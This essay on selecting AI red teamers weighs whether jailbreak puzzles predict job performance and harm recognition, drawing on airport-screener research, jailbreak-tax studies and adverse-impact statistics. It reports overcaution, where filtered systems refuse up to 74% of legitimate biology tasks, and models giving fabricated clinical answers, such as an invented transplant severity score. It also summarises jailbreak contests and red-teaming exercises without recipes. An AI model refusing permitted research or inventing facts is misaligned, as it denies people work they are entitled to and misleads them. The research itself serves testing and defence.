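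Sweden's own test takes three hours. Of the 62 conscripts who took it in 2020, the armed forces chose 30 for training as cyber soldiers, and 27 finished a year later. After a correction for range restriction, the general enrolment test explained 20% of the variation in course scores (a correlation of 0.45), and the two tests together explained 34% (0.58). The gain is substantial but very uncertain with only 27 people. The conscripts also did some of the coursework in groups, which may have distorted individual scores.

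The conscripts also took a practical cyber test, which was probably the part of the process most like a red-teaming challenge, but the article doesn't cover it. The researchers plan to follow the conscripts from training into service, and results from that follow-up would be much more relevant to employers.

Course grades are a reasonable criterion for an army that has to train teenagers from scratch, but they are less useful to an employer that wants someone who can start work next month. Grades also favour people who learn quickly or already know the material. *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard* lists general intellectual capacity and prior experience as the factors related to success on an American course.

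One study did use job performance as the criterion. According to the Swedish review, a 2019 study by Dreibelbis compared 12 measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in various security jobs. The significant correlations were:

- learning orientation (an interest in acquiring new skills): 0.32
- conscientiousness: 0.30
- problem-solving ability: 0.29
- error detection: 0.23
- emotional stability: 0.17

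Technical knowledge had no significant relationship with the ratings. This casts some doubt on using a technical challenge to pick the best security staff, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect, because with 139 people a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be significant. Employers may also have hired these people for their technical knowledge, and the resulting range restriction would hide some of its value. The result for learning orientation may be relevant to red teaming, where last year's methods stop working, but a single study of mixed security jobs is weak support.

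Research on security contestants is closer to red-teaming challenges but provides even less evidence about job performance. *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks* (Wee, Bashir and Memon) surveyed 195 people who had entered New York University's capture-the-flag contest. Contestants rated their confidence at 20 tasks, such as removing malware. Confidence correlated at 0.24 with self-reported contest scores. Among the 88 contestants with security jobs, it correlated at 0.32 with job satisfaction and at 0.37 with feeling that they fitted in at their organisation.

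The survey didn't measure job performance, so it doesn't show whether people who do well in contests also do well at work. Its two modest correlations with confidence, 0.24 and 0.37, are almost no evidence of how contest scores relate to anything at work. With those values, the correlation between contest scores and organisational fit could be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.99.

### Airport screeners

The most useful comparison comes from airport security. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which are extremely rare. As in red teaming, a day without findings may mean that there was nothing to find or that the person missed something.

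Many airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method also gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack.

The airport knows the right answer because its own machine added the weapon, so nobody has to argue about whether a finding counts. A supervisor can't raise the score of an employee they like, and a screener who misses a threat gets a lower score even though no harm followed. Red teamers' employers have no comparable record of the flaws their testers missed.

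Even when the correct answers are known, a reliable score takes a lot of data. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's detection rate reached a reliability of 0.7 after roughly 100 threats. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the growth in reliability well, implies that ten threats would give only 0.19. As screeners improved and more of them approached a perfect score, another ceiling effect raised the number of threats needed for 0.7 from 93 to 189.

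Buser and colleagues also checked whether screeners who detect more projected threats detect more real ones. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of them. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at spotting projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another, so Buser and colleagues' much larger study considerably strengthens the case for this criterion.

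Hiring tests for screeners predict how well they detect threats on the job. In 2006 Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger described a test of 256 X-ray images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. Candidates see each image for four seconds and decide whether the bag is safe. Among 86 screeners, test scores correlated at 0.41 with detection of projected threats over 17 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.57, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

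These 86 people were already screeners when they took the test, so the study was concurrent. Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners whom the airport had hired using the test with 453 whom it had hired without it. The group hired using the test was newer and did much better on a second image test about a year after joining. Hiring method still accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores after adjustments for age and experience.

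This comparison is weaker than it looks. The newer screeners had about one year's experience and the others had 2 to 26 years, so the groups didn't overlap and the adjustment for experience is partly guesswork. The newer screeners were also about 14 years younger on average. The outcome was another X-ray image test rather than work at the checkpoint.

An American team found similar results with a shorter test. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, also tested officers who already had the job, giving them 72 simulated bags to search on a tablet. Those who did better on the tablet were faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

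Both teams have a commercial interest in such tests. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2017) disclosed in a conference abstract of the same work that two of them co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance. Adrian Schwaninger, who co-wrote both the 2006 paper and the study of projected threats, is affiliated with CASRA, a Zurich research centre that markets the 256-image test to employers in *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners*. Such interests are common in research on hiring tests and don't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers without them would be welcome. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that many European airports already test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them.

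### What the screener studies suggest for red teaming

There are good reasons why the correlation of 0.41 is higher than the uncorrected average of 0.26 for work samples. Screening an image is one short task that people repeat thousands of times, and the hiring test is nearly identical to it. Job performance is scored against right answers over more than a year of work. Red teaming has none of these advantages, so a red-teaming challenge of similar quality will probably correlate less with job performance.

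The test's design also suggests a way to deal with outdated knowledge. Its designers wanted to measure how well people cope with cluttered bags, overlapping objects and odd angles, an ability they believed training only partly improves. They used only guns and knives, which everyone recognises, and removed the colours that give experienced screeners an advantage. A red-teaming employer could similarly give all candidates an unfamiliar system and a short introduction to the known attacks, so that scores depend less on what candidates have already read.

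Knowledge still matters. Among working screeners, scores on a test that covered many kinds of prohibited items correlated with detection on the job at 0.54, compared with 0.41 for the test of visual ability. An employer that needs productive testers immediately may reasonably reward knowledge of current attacks, while one that expects testers to stay for several years has more reason to test how they handle something new.

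Developers could also copy the idea of projected threats by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many each tester finds. This would distinguish a careful search from a lazy one. But a planted flaw might take hours to find, so no tester would face 100 of them in a few months. The developer would also have to check that people who find planted flaws also find real ones.

### How strong a conclusion the evidence supports

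A red-teaming challenge probably predicts later performance to some extent. Practical tests predict performance in many jobs, and the screener studies show that they can do so in a job that consists of looking for rare threats. For a challenge with several tasks and a written report, a validity between 0.2 and 0.4 is a reasonable guess. For a single jailbreak puzzle, 0.1 to 0.2 seems more likely, because one task gives an unreliable score and covers little of the job. These are judgements based on evidence from neighbouring fields, and a study of red teaming itself could easily contradict them.

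On this evidence, an employer can defend using a cheap challenge to help decide whom to interview, but not telling a rejected applicant or a client that the challenge has been validated for this job.

Other employers with unusual security jobs have commissioned their own research. AIR's *Behavioral Detection Officer Selection System (TSA)* describes how the research organisation developed a selection system for the US Transportation Security Administration's behaviour detection officers. AIR analysed the job across the country, built work samples, an interview and a measure of performance, and then tested whether scores on the work samples and interview predicted that measure.

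For red teaming, even a study of current staff would help, provided that someone who doesn't know the scores rates the findings. Confidence in challenges should rise if high scorers find a greater number of distinct, serious flaws than low scorers given the same targets and hours. It should rise further if they still do better after a new model is released. It should fall if contest winners do no better than other hires after a year, or if their lead disappears when everyone works the same hours.

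A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. Few red teams are that large, so several employers would probably have to pool their data.

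## Whether puzzles select for jailbreak skill or for recognising harm

A challenge could predict how many jailbreaks a tester will produce and still favour people who can't tell which ones matter. Test designers call the ability that a test should measure the "construct". A test, like a criterion, can be deficient, which is called construct under-representation, or contaminated, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. A driving test in an empty car park under-represents driving because it leaves out traffic. If the examiner speaks only French, the scores also depend on how well candidates know French.

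A jailbreak puzzle does not test whether a candidate recognises harm, and it may reward knowledge of a trick that works on only one model.

The more serious of the two problems is that puzzles don't test harm recognition. The argument against puzzles is that they reward people for reaching a target the designer chose, but red teamers also have to notice harms that nobody specified in advance. On this argument, people who are good at reaching targets are only slightly better than others at noticing harms, so an employer that hires the best puzzle-solvers will get people whose harm recognition is not much above average.

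The claims about puzzles and about the job are largely right. It is plausible that skill at jailbreaking and skill at recognising harm are only loosely related, but nobody seems to have tested this properly.

### Targets that someone else chose

Even large challenges with expert entrants often have fixed targets. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten set questions about biological and chemical safety. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes a similar programme with five questions, for people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosafety. Entrants didn't have to work out which answers would be dangerous, because OpenAI had decided that when it wrote the questions. This design makes sense for a company testing whether its safeguards hold, but an employer learns little from the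 result about whether the winner could have written the questions.

When the target is less clear-cut than a secret string, the score depends on what the judge counts as reaching it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between instruction compliance (the model did what the request asked) and harmful consequence (the output could cause harm). In one of its examples, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The model complied, but nobody would believe the story. A program that only checks for refusals would count this as a successful attack.

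Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges used in previous research. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and counted 48 successes. The eight judges disagreed with one another about 39 of them. This suggests that automated judges are least dependable on successful attacks, the outputs that matter most, though the finding relies on one person's labels.

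Designers often don't define harm themselves. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the automated judge. An employer that builds a challenge from a public set of harmful requests also adopts someone else's view of what is harmful, and candidates score points for agreeing with that view.

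### Harms that nobody specified

Letting candidates choose their own targets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared the topics of attacks from several red-teaming exercises with those of conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, against 0.5% of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 study, where crowdworkers chose their own topics, and 0.4% of those in a public contest at DEF CON in 2023. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the attacks in Anthropic's study but 0.4% of the flagged conversations.

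Users also flag answers that are merely useless, and the models differed, so these figures exaggerate the gap in harm. But people who are told to make a model misbehave seem to look mostly for answers that resemble misbehaviour, and to overlook bad advice.

People's knowledge also affects what they attack. The models in Anthropic's study were trained partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that tested whether the models could write harmful programs. They thought domain experts might have tried some. They could also have suggested such attacks in the instructions, but they had deliberately kept those open to encourage creativity. Feffer and colleagues conclude from their review of instructions that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery."

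Medicine provides the clearest examples of harm without a jailbreak. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop with 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background. They worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The organisers told them to assume good intentions and ask questions a clinician might really ask. In about two hours, the groups reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers.

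One group described a 79-year-old with severe knee pain and asked about surgical options. GPT-4o recommended a total knee replacement, although the symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa, neither of which is a good reason for that operation. Another group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. A third asked which of two patients should get a liver transplant first. A different model made up a severity score for one of them and used it to choose.

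All three answers were fluent and sounded helpful. Someone who knows how to get past safeguards but has no medical training would probably have found nothing wrong with the knee advice. But anyone who thought to try the same picture twice could have caught the X-ray error.

The workshop doesn't show how much difference the clinicians made, because every group included them. The organisers also didn't record how often the models answered well. When they retried the prompts two to four months later, many of the failures had disappeared, in some cases on the same model. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) also reports that clinician-supervised exercises found critical errors that standard tests miss, but a controlled comparison would be more convincing.

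The same advice about when to sell shares may be ordinary financial planning for one client and help with insider trading for another. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) argues that general safety categories miss much financial harm because it depends on the user's intent, the market context and whether anyone could carry out the advice. But the paper tests an automated attacker, and no published exercise seems to have measured whether finance specialists spot these harms better than other red teamers.

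### Who recognises harm

Ganguli and colleagues admitted that some of their crowdworkers' attacks took expertise to evaluate, and that they weren't sure the workers had it. Someone who doesn't know chemistry, for instance, would struggle to tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. Wan and colleagues had the same problem when labelling. Someone with programming experience can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

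Harm recognition is probably several abilities. A nurse who immediately spots a dangerous dose may be no better than anyone else at spotting illegal investment advice. Jailbreak skill could be closely related to harm recognition in computer security and almost unrelated to it in medicine.

Personal background matters too, at least for some harms. In the STAR study, 225 people attacked a model in 8,360 conversations. In some of these, attackers had instructions to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. The researchers also compared how members and outsiders judged these conversations.

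| | Members of the group | Outsiders | Chance of such a gap if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations they judged to break the rules | 45% | 39% | 1% |
| Their attacks that broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| Their attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 10% |

The paper gives the outsiders' flagging rate as 30% in its text but as 38% or 39% in its tables. The difference in judgement came mainly from hate speech, where members flagged 50% of conversations and outsiders flagged 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

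Belonging to the targeted group thus affected how people judged outputs but had no clear effect on how well they attacked. This is the closest thing to a published comparison of the two abilities, and it fits the view that they are separate. But it compares only group averages, so the best attackers within each group could still be the best judges of harm.

Flagging more conversations also doesn't necessarily mean judging them better. Members more often objected to indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets should have priority in judging it, which is reasonable but doesn't establish who is more accurate.

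Google DeepMind may already have the data to answer this question for this kind of harm. The study had 313 participants, of whom 225 attacked the model and 286 judged conversations, so at least 198 people did both. The researchers could correlate each person's success as an attacker with how closely that person's judgements matched those of others who rated the same conversations. With 198 people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.06 to 0.33 for a correlation of 0.2, and about 0.50 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.6. The researchers could therefore distinguish a weak relationship from a strong one, after correcting for the noise in each person's scores.

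### Attackers with a personal stake

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul tried to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Many South Koreans regard this group as inferior to students and graduates of the capital's leading universities. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49.

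With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77. The participants also judged their own attacks, which is a bigger problem. Someone who notices bias easily will count more answers as biased, and so record more successes without being any better at attacking. This could produce a positive correlation even if the two abilities were unrelated.

Participants in the study identified 139 instances of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' answers. The most common kind, with 35 instances, was an unstated assumption that regional universities or their students were inferior. In another 27, the chatbot described discrimination as a plain fact without criticising it. Some answers advised the graduate to overcome the problem alone. An outsider might have read these as realistic careers advice, and a filter for insults would have missed them.

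Participants in the Korean study believed that their experience also made them better attackers, because it suggested follow-up questions that an outsider wouldn't think of. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether they were right. The STAR study found no clear advantage of this kind, perhaps because its American participants all knew the common stereotypes about race and gender, whoever the target was.

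Participants' distress also rose sharply during the session, and five of the 20 reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. An employer testing this form of harm recognition has good reason to ask candidates to judge existing outputs rather than elicit insults about themselves.

None of these studies compares domain specialists with skilled jailbreakers on the same model. A study that did would need both groups to attack the model and judge the same set of outputs, with the same time and instructions.

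### Whether a successful jailbreak is harmful

A defender of puzzles could argue that recognising harm matters less than it seems, because if a capable model answers a question it should have refused, the answer is probably dangerous, and nobody needs special knowledge to see that. This argument depends on how good jailbroken answers are.

Researchers can't easily check whether dangerous instructions work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke them, and compared the answers with those of the original models. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

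jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak, so a model that drops from 90% of questions right to 45% has a tax of 50%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found taxes ranging from very little to 92%. Some jailbreaks got past refusals about equally often but had very different taxes, so a contest that counted only successful bypasses would have scored them about the same.

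The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, has since fallen. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, on five sets of biology questions. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when given the maximum time to think. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, and a preliminary test on a task for AI agents found an average loss of 40%.

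These results partly support those who defend puzzles. When a tester gets a strong chatbot to answer a dangerous question, the answer is now likely to be nearly as accurate as the model can make it, so the number of successful jailbreaks is a better guide to harm than it was in early 2025.

However, both studies kept the underlying question the same, and a red teamer may change it. In Anthropic's test of its filters, Sharma and colleagues found that most reports had reworded the harmful questions, often in vaguer terms. This helps to explain why many high-scoring answers lacked usable detail, since an answer can be accurate for the reworded question but useless for the original harmful one.

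Specialists also notice errors that a jailbreak score does not capture. For its 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours with a version without trained refusals. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but also found incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. Someone without laboratory experience would probably have marked the same answers as complete successes.

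AI may be eroding this advantage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments beat the expert baseline on several sets of questions when they had access to several models. The researchers remark that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what models produce. A tester without a biology degree can therefore probably check more answers than before. But those novices were given their questions, whereas a tester has to suspect an answer that looks fine before they can catch the mistaken advice about the knee.

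### What an employer gets by selecting on puzzles

How much all this matters for hiring depends on the correlation between the two abilities. Suppose 1,000 people take a puzzle that measures jailbreak skill perfectly, that both abilities follow a bell curve, and that the employer takes the 100 highest scorers. These 100 people average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in jailbreak skill. If the two abilities correlate at *r*, then

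average harm recognition of those selected = 1.75 × *r*

in standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. The table also shows how many of the 100 applicants who are best at recognising harm would get through. If the employer selected at random, ten would.

| Correlation between the abilities | Average harm recognition of those selected | Of the 100 best at recognising harm, number selected | Average harm recognition if the puzzle has a reliability of 0.20 |
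|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 27 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 39 | 0.47 |

At a correlation of 0.2, someone at the selected group's average recognises harm better than about 64% of applicants. At 0.6, the figure is about 85%, but the puzzle still screens out 61 of the 100 people who are best at recognising harm.

The last column is more realistic for a single puzzle, because luck affects who scores highest. A reliability of 0.20, which is typical of one task in other practical tests, cuts the benefit by more than half. A single puzzle would therefore select only modestly for harm recognition, even if the underlying abilities were closely related.

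The correlation between jailbreak skill and harm recognition is unknown. It is probably above zero, because intelligence, persistence and experience with language models should help with both. But it could be low, judging by research on other jobs, where work sample scores correlate at about 0.32 with mental ability. If jailbreak skill and harm recognition each correlated with mental ability at that level and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.10 (0.32 × 0.32). Shared knowledge of how models behave would raise this, perhaps by a lot.

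Impressions from existing teams are a poor guide to whether people who are good at jailbreaking are also good at recognising harm. An employer that hires people who are outstanding at either will reject most applicants who are mediocre at both. The best jailbreakers on its team will then tend to look weak at recognising harm, and vice versa. The two abilities could therefore seem opposed within the team even if they go together among applicants.

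### Experts who can't get past refusals

The best argument for testing jailbreak skill is that a well-defended model may refuse every dangerous question, and a virologist who can't get past the refusals will learn little about how much dangerous information it could provide. In Gray Swan's contest for attacks on AI agents, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, so a specialist with no experience of such attacks could easily spend a week on it without succeeding.

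This argument is weaker when the harm isn't obvious from the request. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 specialists write 107 biology tasks for AI agents. In 46 of them, the request resembles ordinary research, and the hazard becomes clear only to someone who analyses the accompanying data. The other 61 are legitimate tasks based on published research. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% for the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% for the legitimate ones.

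Systems that refused more requests of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model reasoned about it. Wintermute and colleagues suggest that these systems were reacting to the wording of the request rather than the biology.

A specialist who understands where the hazard lies can sometimes get a model to attempt a dangerous task without a jailbreak. But the filters may also block harmless work because it uses the normal vocabulary of virology, and the specialist would then need a colleague who knows how the filters behave. The study counted any attempt at a task as acceptance, so a model that accepted a hazardous task may still have done it badly.

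Developers can spare specialists the need to jailbreak a model by giving them a version without refusals, as OpenAI did for its seven experts. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested that version. Such tests show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but somebody with jailbreak skill still has to test whether anyone could get past them.

### Pairing the two skills

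An employer doesn't need both skills in every person if it can combine them in a team. The healthcare workshop put clinicians and technical people in the same groups. In the STAR study, medical professionals and fact-checkers judged conversations in their fields, regardless of who had carried out the attack. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to build a safer medical model, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks over two months. As judges, they didn't need to know how to break a model. At least two licensed clinicians reviewed each of the hardest items, and the researchers removed or rewrote those the experts couldn't agree on.

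Some people have both skills. According to VentureBeat, 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to extract dangerous biological information from ChatGPT agent before its release. An employer that can recruit such people should, but there are probably too few of them to cover every field in which a model could do harm.

A puzzle is a reasonable way to choose someone to get past safeguards. It does much more damage as a first screen for every applicant, because the specialists the team needs to judge outputs may never reach the interview. In the example with 1,000 applicants and a correlation of 0.2, it would turn away 83 of the 100 best. An employer that plans to pair the skills therefore has to advertise and test for them separately. For harms such as stereotyping, the employer also has a practical reason, apart from fairness, to want judges from several backgrounds.

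Pairing a jailbreaker with a specialist works only if the jailbreaker knows when to ask for help. A tester who mistakes a dangerous answer for a harmless one won't pass it on. Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting crowdworkers mark attacks that need expertise to evaluate. Even someone hired only for jailbreak skill therefore needs to notice when an output might be serious and lies outside their own knowledge. An employer could test for this cheaply by showing candidates a dozen outputs from different fields and asking which ones they would send to an expert, and why.

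## Adverse impact and its trade-off with validity

A test can predict job performance well and still have adverse impact, meaning that it selects one legally protected group at a substantially lower rate than another. Employers of red teamers have a practical as well as a legal reason to care about this, because people from different backgrounds notice different harms.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to decide whether a difference in selection rates between groups is substantial. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the ratio is below 0.80, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. For example, a firm that interviews 30 of 100 white applicants and 12 of 60 Black applicants has selection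 rates of 30% and 20%. The ratio is 0.67, so the firm fails the test.

With few applicants, the ratio depends heavily on chance. Suppose 8 of 40 men pass a challenge, and ten women each have the same 20% chance of passing. There is a 38% chance that at most one woman passes, making the ratio 0.50 or lower even though the challenge treats men and women alike. The Guidelines make allowance for small numbers, which is relevant to most red teams because they hire few people.

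The ratio also changes with the pass mark, so researchers compare tests by the standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

At a *d* of 0.5, about 31% of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with half when the two groups have the same average (a *d* of zero).

### How large the gaps are

Most of the research compares the scores of Black and white Americans. Sackett and colleagues found the largest gap on tests of general mental ability (0.79), followed by work samples (0.67), job knowledge tests (0.54) and structured interviews (0.23). The job knowledge figure comes from people who already had the job, so range restriction probably makes it too small.

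Twenty years ago, most hiring researchers recommended work samples partly because the accepted gap was only 0.38. *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* (Roth, Bobko and colleagues, 2008) found that this estimate included tests that weren't work samples and was affected by range restriction. Among job applicants, the gap was 0.73.

The gap also depended on what an exercise measured. Ratings of cognitive skills and job knowledge had an average gap of 0.80, about the same as a mental ability test, while the gaps for social skills ran from 0.21 to 0.27. The work-sample format therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap. A jailbreak puzzle that rewards technical knowledge and quick reasoning may have a gap near 0.80. An exercise like Silent Signal's, in which the candidate explains a finding to a mock chief executive, may have a smaller one, although it still requires some technical knowledge.

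No published study appears to report group differences on any AI red-teaming test. The best available estimate comes from figures for other work samples, but these don't cover differences between men and women or between native and non-native English speakers.

Requiring a minimum number of years in a similar job, as employers sometimes do, would be a poor replacement for a challenge. Sackett and colleagues give years of experience a gap of 0.49 and a validity of only 0.07, so the employer would lose most of the challenge's validity while keeping most of its gap.

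### From a gap to a pass rate

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and an employer sets the pass mark so that 20% of white applicants pass. The pass mark is then 0.84 standard deviations above the white average. If *d* is 0.67, the pass mark is 0.84 + 0.67 = 1.51 standard deviations above the Black average, and only 6.5% of Black applicants pass. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.33. If *d* is 0.23, 14% of Black applicants pass and the ratio is 0.71.

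The table applies the same calculation to other methods and to an easier pass mark.

| Method | *d* | Ratio if 20% of white applicants pass | Ratio if 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Work sample | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Assessment centre | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
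| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Even a structured interview fails the four-fifths rule if the employer takes only the top fifth of applicants. At that pass mark, a method needs a *d* of about 0.15 or less for the ratio of Black to white pass rates to reach 0.80. A more lenient pass mark raises the ratio. If 90% of white applicants pass a work sample with a *d* of 0.67, 73% of Black applicants also pass, and the ratio is 0.81. An employer that uses a challenge only to turn away people who lack basic skills may therefore have no adverse impact by this measure, but using the same challenge to select a few top scorers produces a large adverse impact.

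A strict first screen also limits how much later steps can reduce adverse impact. If 400 white and 100 Black applicants take a puzzle with a *d* of 0.67 and the top 20% of the white applicants pass, about 80 white applicants and six or seven Black applicants reach the interview. Even if the interviewers select both groups at the same rate, the ratio of Black to white selection rates for the whole process stays at 0.33.

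### Group differences and biased predictions

A gap in average scores doesn't show that a test is biased. Hiring researchers call a test biased in prediction if people from different groups who get the same score perform differently on the job, on average. Suppose that Black and white testers who scored 70 on a challenge find the same number of serious flaws in their first year, on average, and that this holds at every other score. The challenge then predicts without bias, however far apart the two groups' average scores are. If Black testers instead find more serious flaws than white testers with the same score, the challenge underrates Black candidates.

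Native English speakers would probably outscore other candidates on a puzzle that depends on English wordplay. That gap might reflect a real difference in job performance if the work is attacking an English-language chatbot. But if the team also tests models in Hindi and Arabic, the same puzzle could underrate the bilingual candidates the team most needs.

A test can be free of bias in this sense and still produce a much larger gap than the job does. If the same line predicts performance from scores in both groups, then

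gap in performance = validity × gap in scores

If a test's validity is 0.33 and the score gap is 0.67 standard deviations, the two groups differ by only 0.22 standard deviations in how well they would do the job. An employer that could select on future performance, and took the best 20% of white applicants, would also take about 14% of Black applicants. A test cutoff that passes 20% of white applicants passes only 6.5% of Black applicants. An employer using any imprecise test will reject some people who would have done well, but here it rejects a larger share of the good candidates in the lower-scoring group. Employers therefore have reason to improve a test's reliability and validity even if they are satisfied that it is unbiased.

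To check a test for bias, an employer needs test scores and performance measures for enough people in each group. The performance measure also has to be fair, because if a supervisor underrates people whose test scores are also too low, the test will appear to predict their performance accurately. Rating findings without knowing who produced them reduces this risk.

### Combining tests

Some of the methods that predict job performance best have large score gaps between groups, and some with small gaps predict it badly. Hiring researchers call this the validity–diversity trade-off. An employer that uses several methods can adjust the trade-off by changing how much each method counts.

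Take a work sample with a validity of 0.33 and a gap of 0.67, and a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and a gap of 0.23. Put both scores on the same scale, give them weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between them. For the combined score,

validity = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂) / *S*

gap = (*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂) / *S*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the validities, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the gaps, and *S* = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*r*₁₂). The table assumes that the two methods correlate at 0.30.

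| Weight on the work sample | Validity | Gap (*d*) | Ratio if 20% of white applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 39% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Validity peaks when the work sample has a weight of about 39%. Equal weights give a slightly lower validity (0.465 against 0.471) and a larger gap, so there is no reason to choose them. A set of weights is Pareto-optimal if no other set raises validity without widening the gap, or narrows the gap without lowering validity. In this example, only weights on the work sample from zero to about 39% are Pareto-optimal.

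The best choice among the Pareto-optimal weights can't be determined mathematically, because it depends on how much validity the employer would give up for a smaller gap. The validity lost for a given reduction in the gap also varies across these weights. Reducing the work sample's weight from 39% to 25% lowers validity by less than 0.01 and cuts the gap from 0.49 to 0.40. Dropping the work sample altogether lowers validity by another 0.04 and cuts the gap to 0.23.

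Adding a method with a small gap reduces the combined gap by less than the average of the two gaps would suggest. At equal weights, the two gaps average 0.45, but the gap in the combined score is 0.56. Averaging the scores cancels some of the individual variation but not the difference between the groups, so that difference becomes larger relative to the spread of scores.

Such weights are imprecise for a small employer. A validity estimated from a few dozen hires could easily be off by 0.2, enough to change the best weight substantially. The correlation of 0.30 is also an assumption. Rough weights based on published averages and on what the job involves will often do as well as weights fitted to a small sample.

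### What it costs to drop mental ability tests

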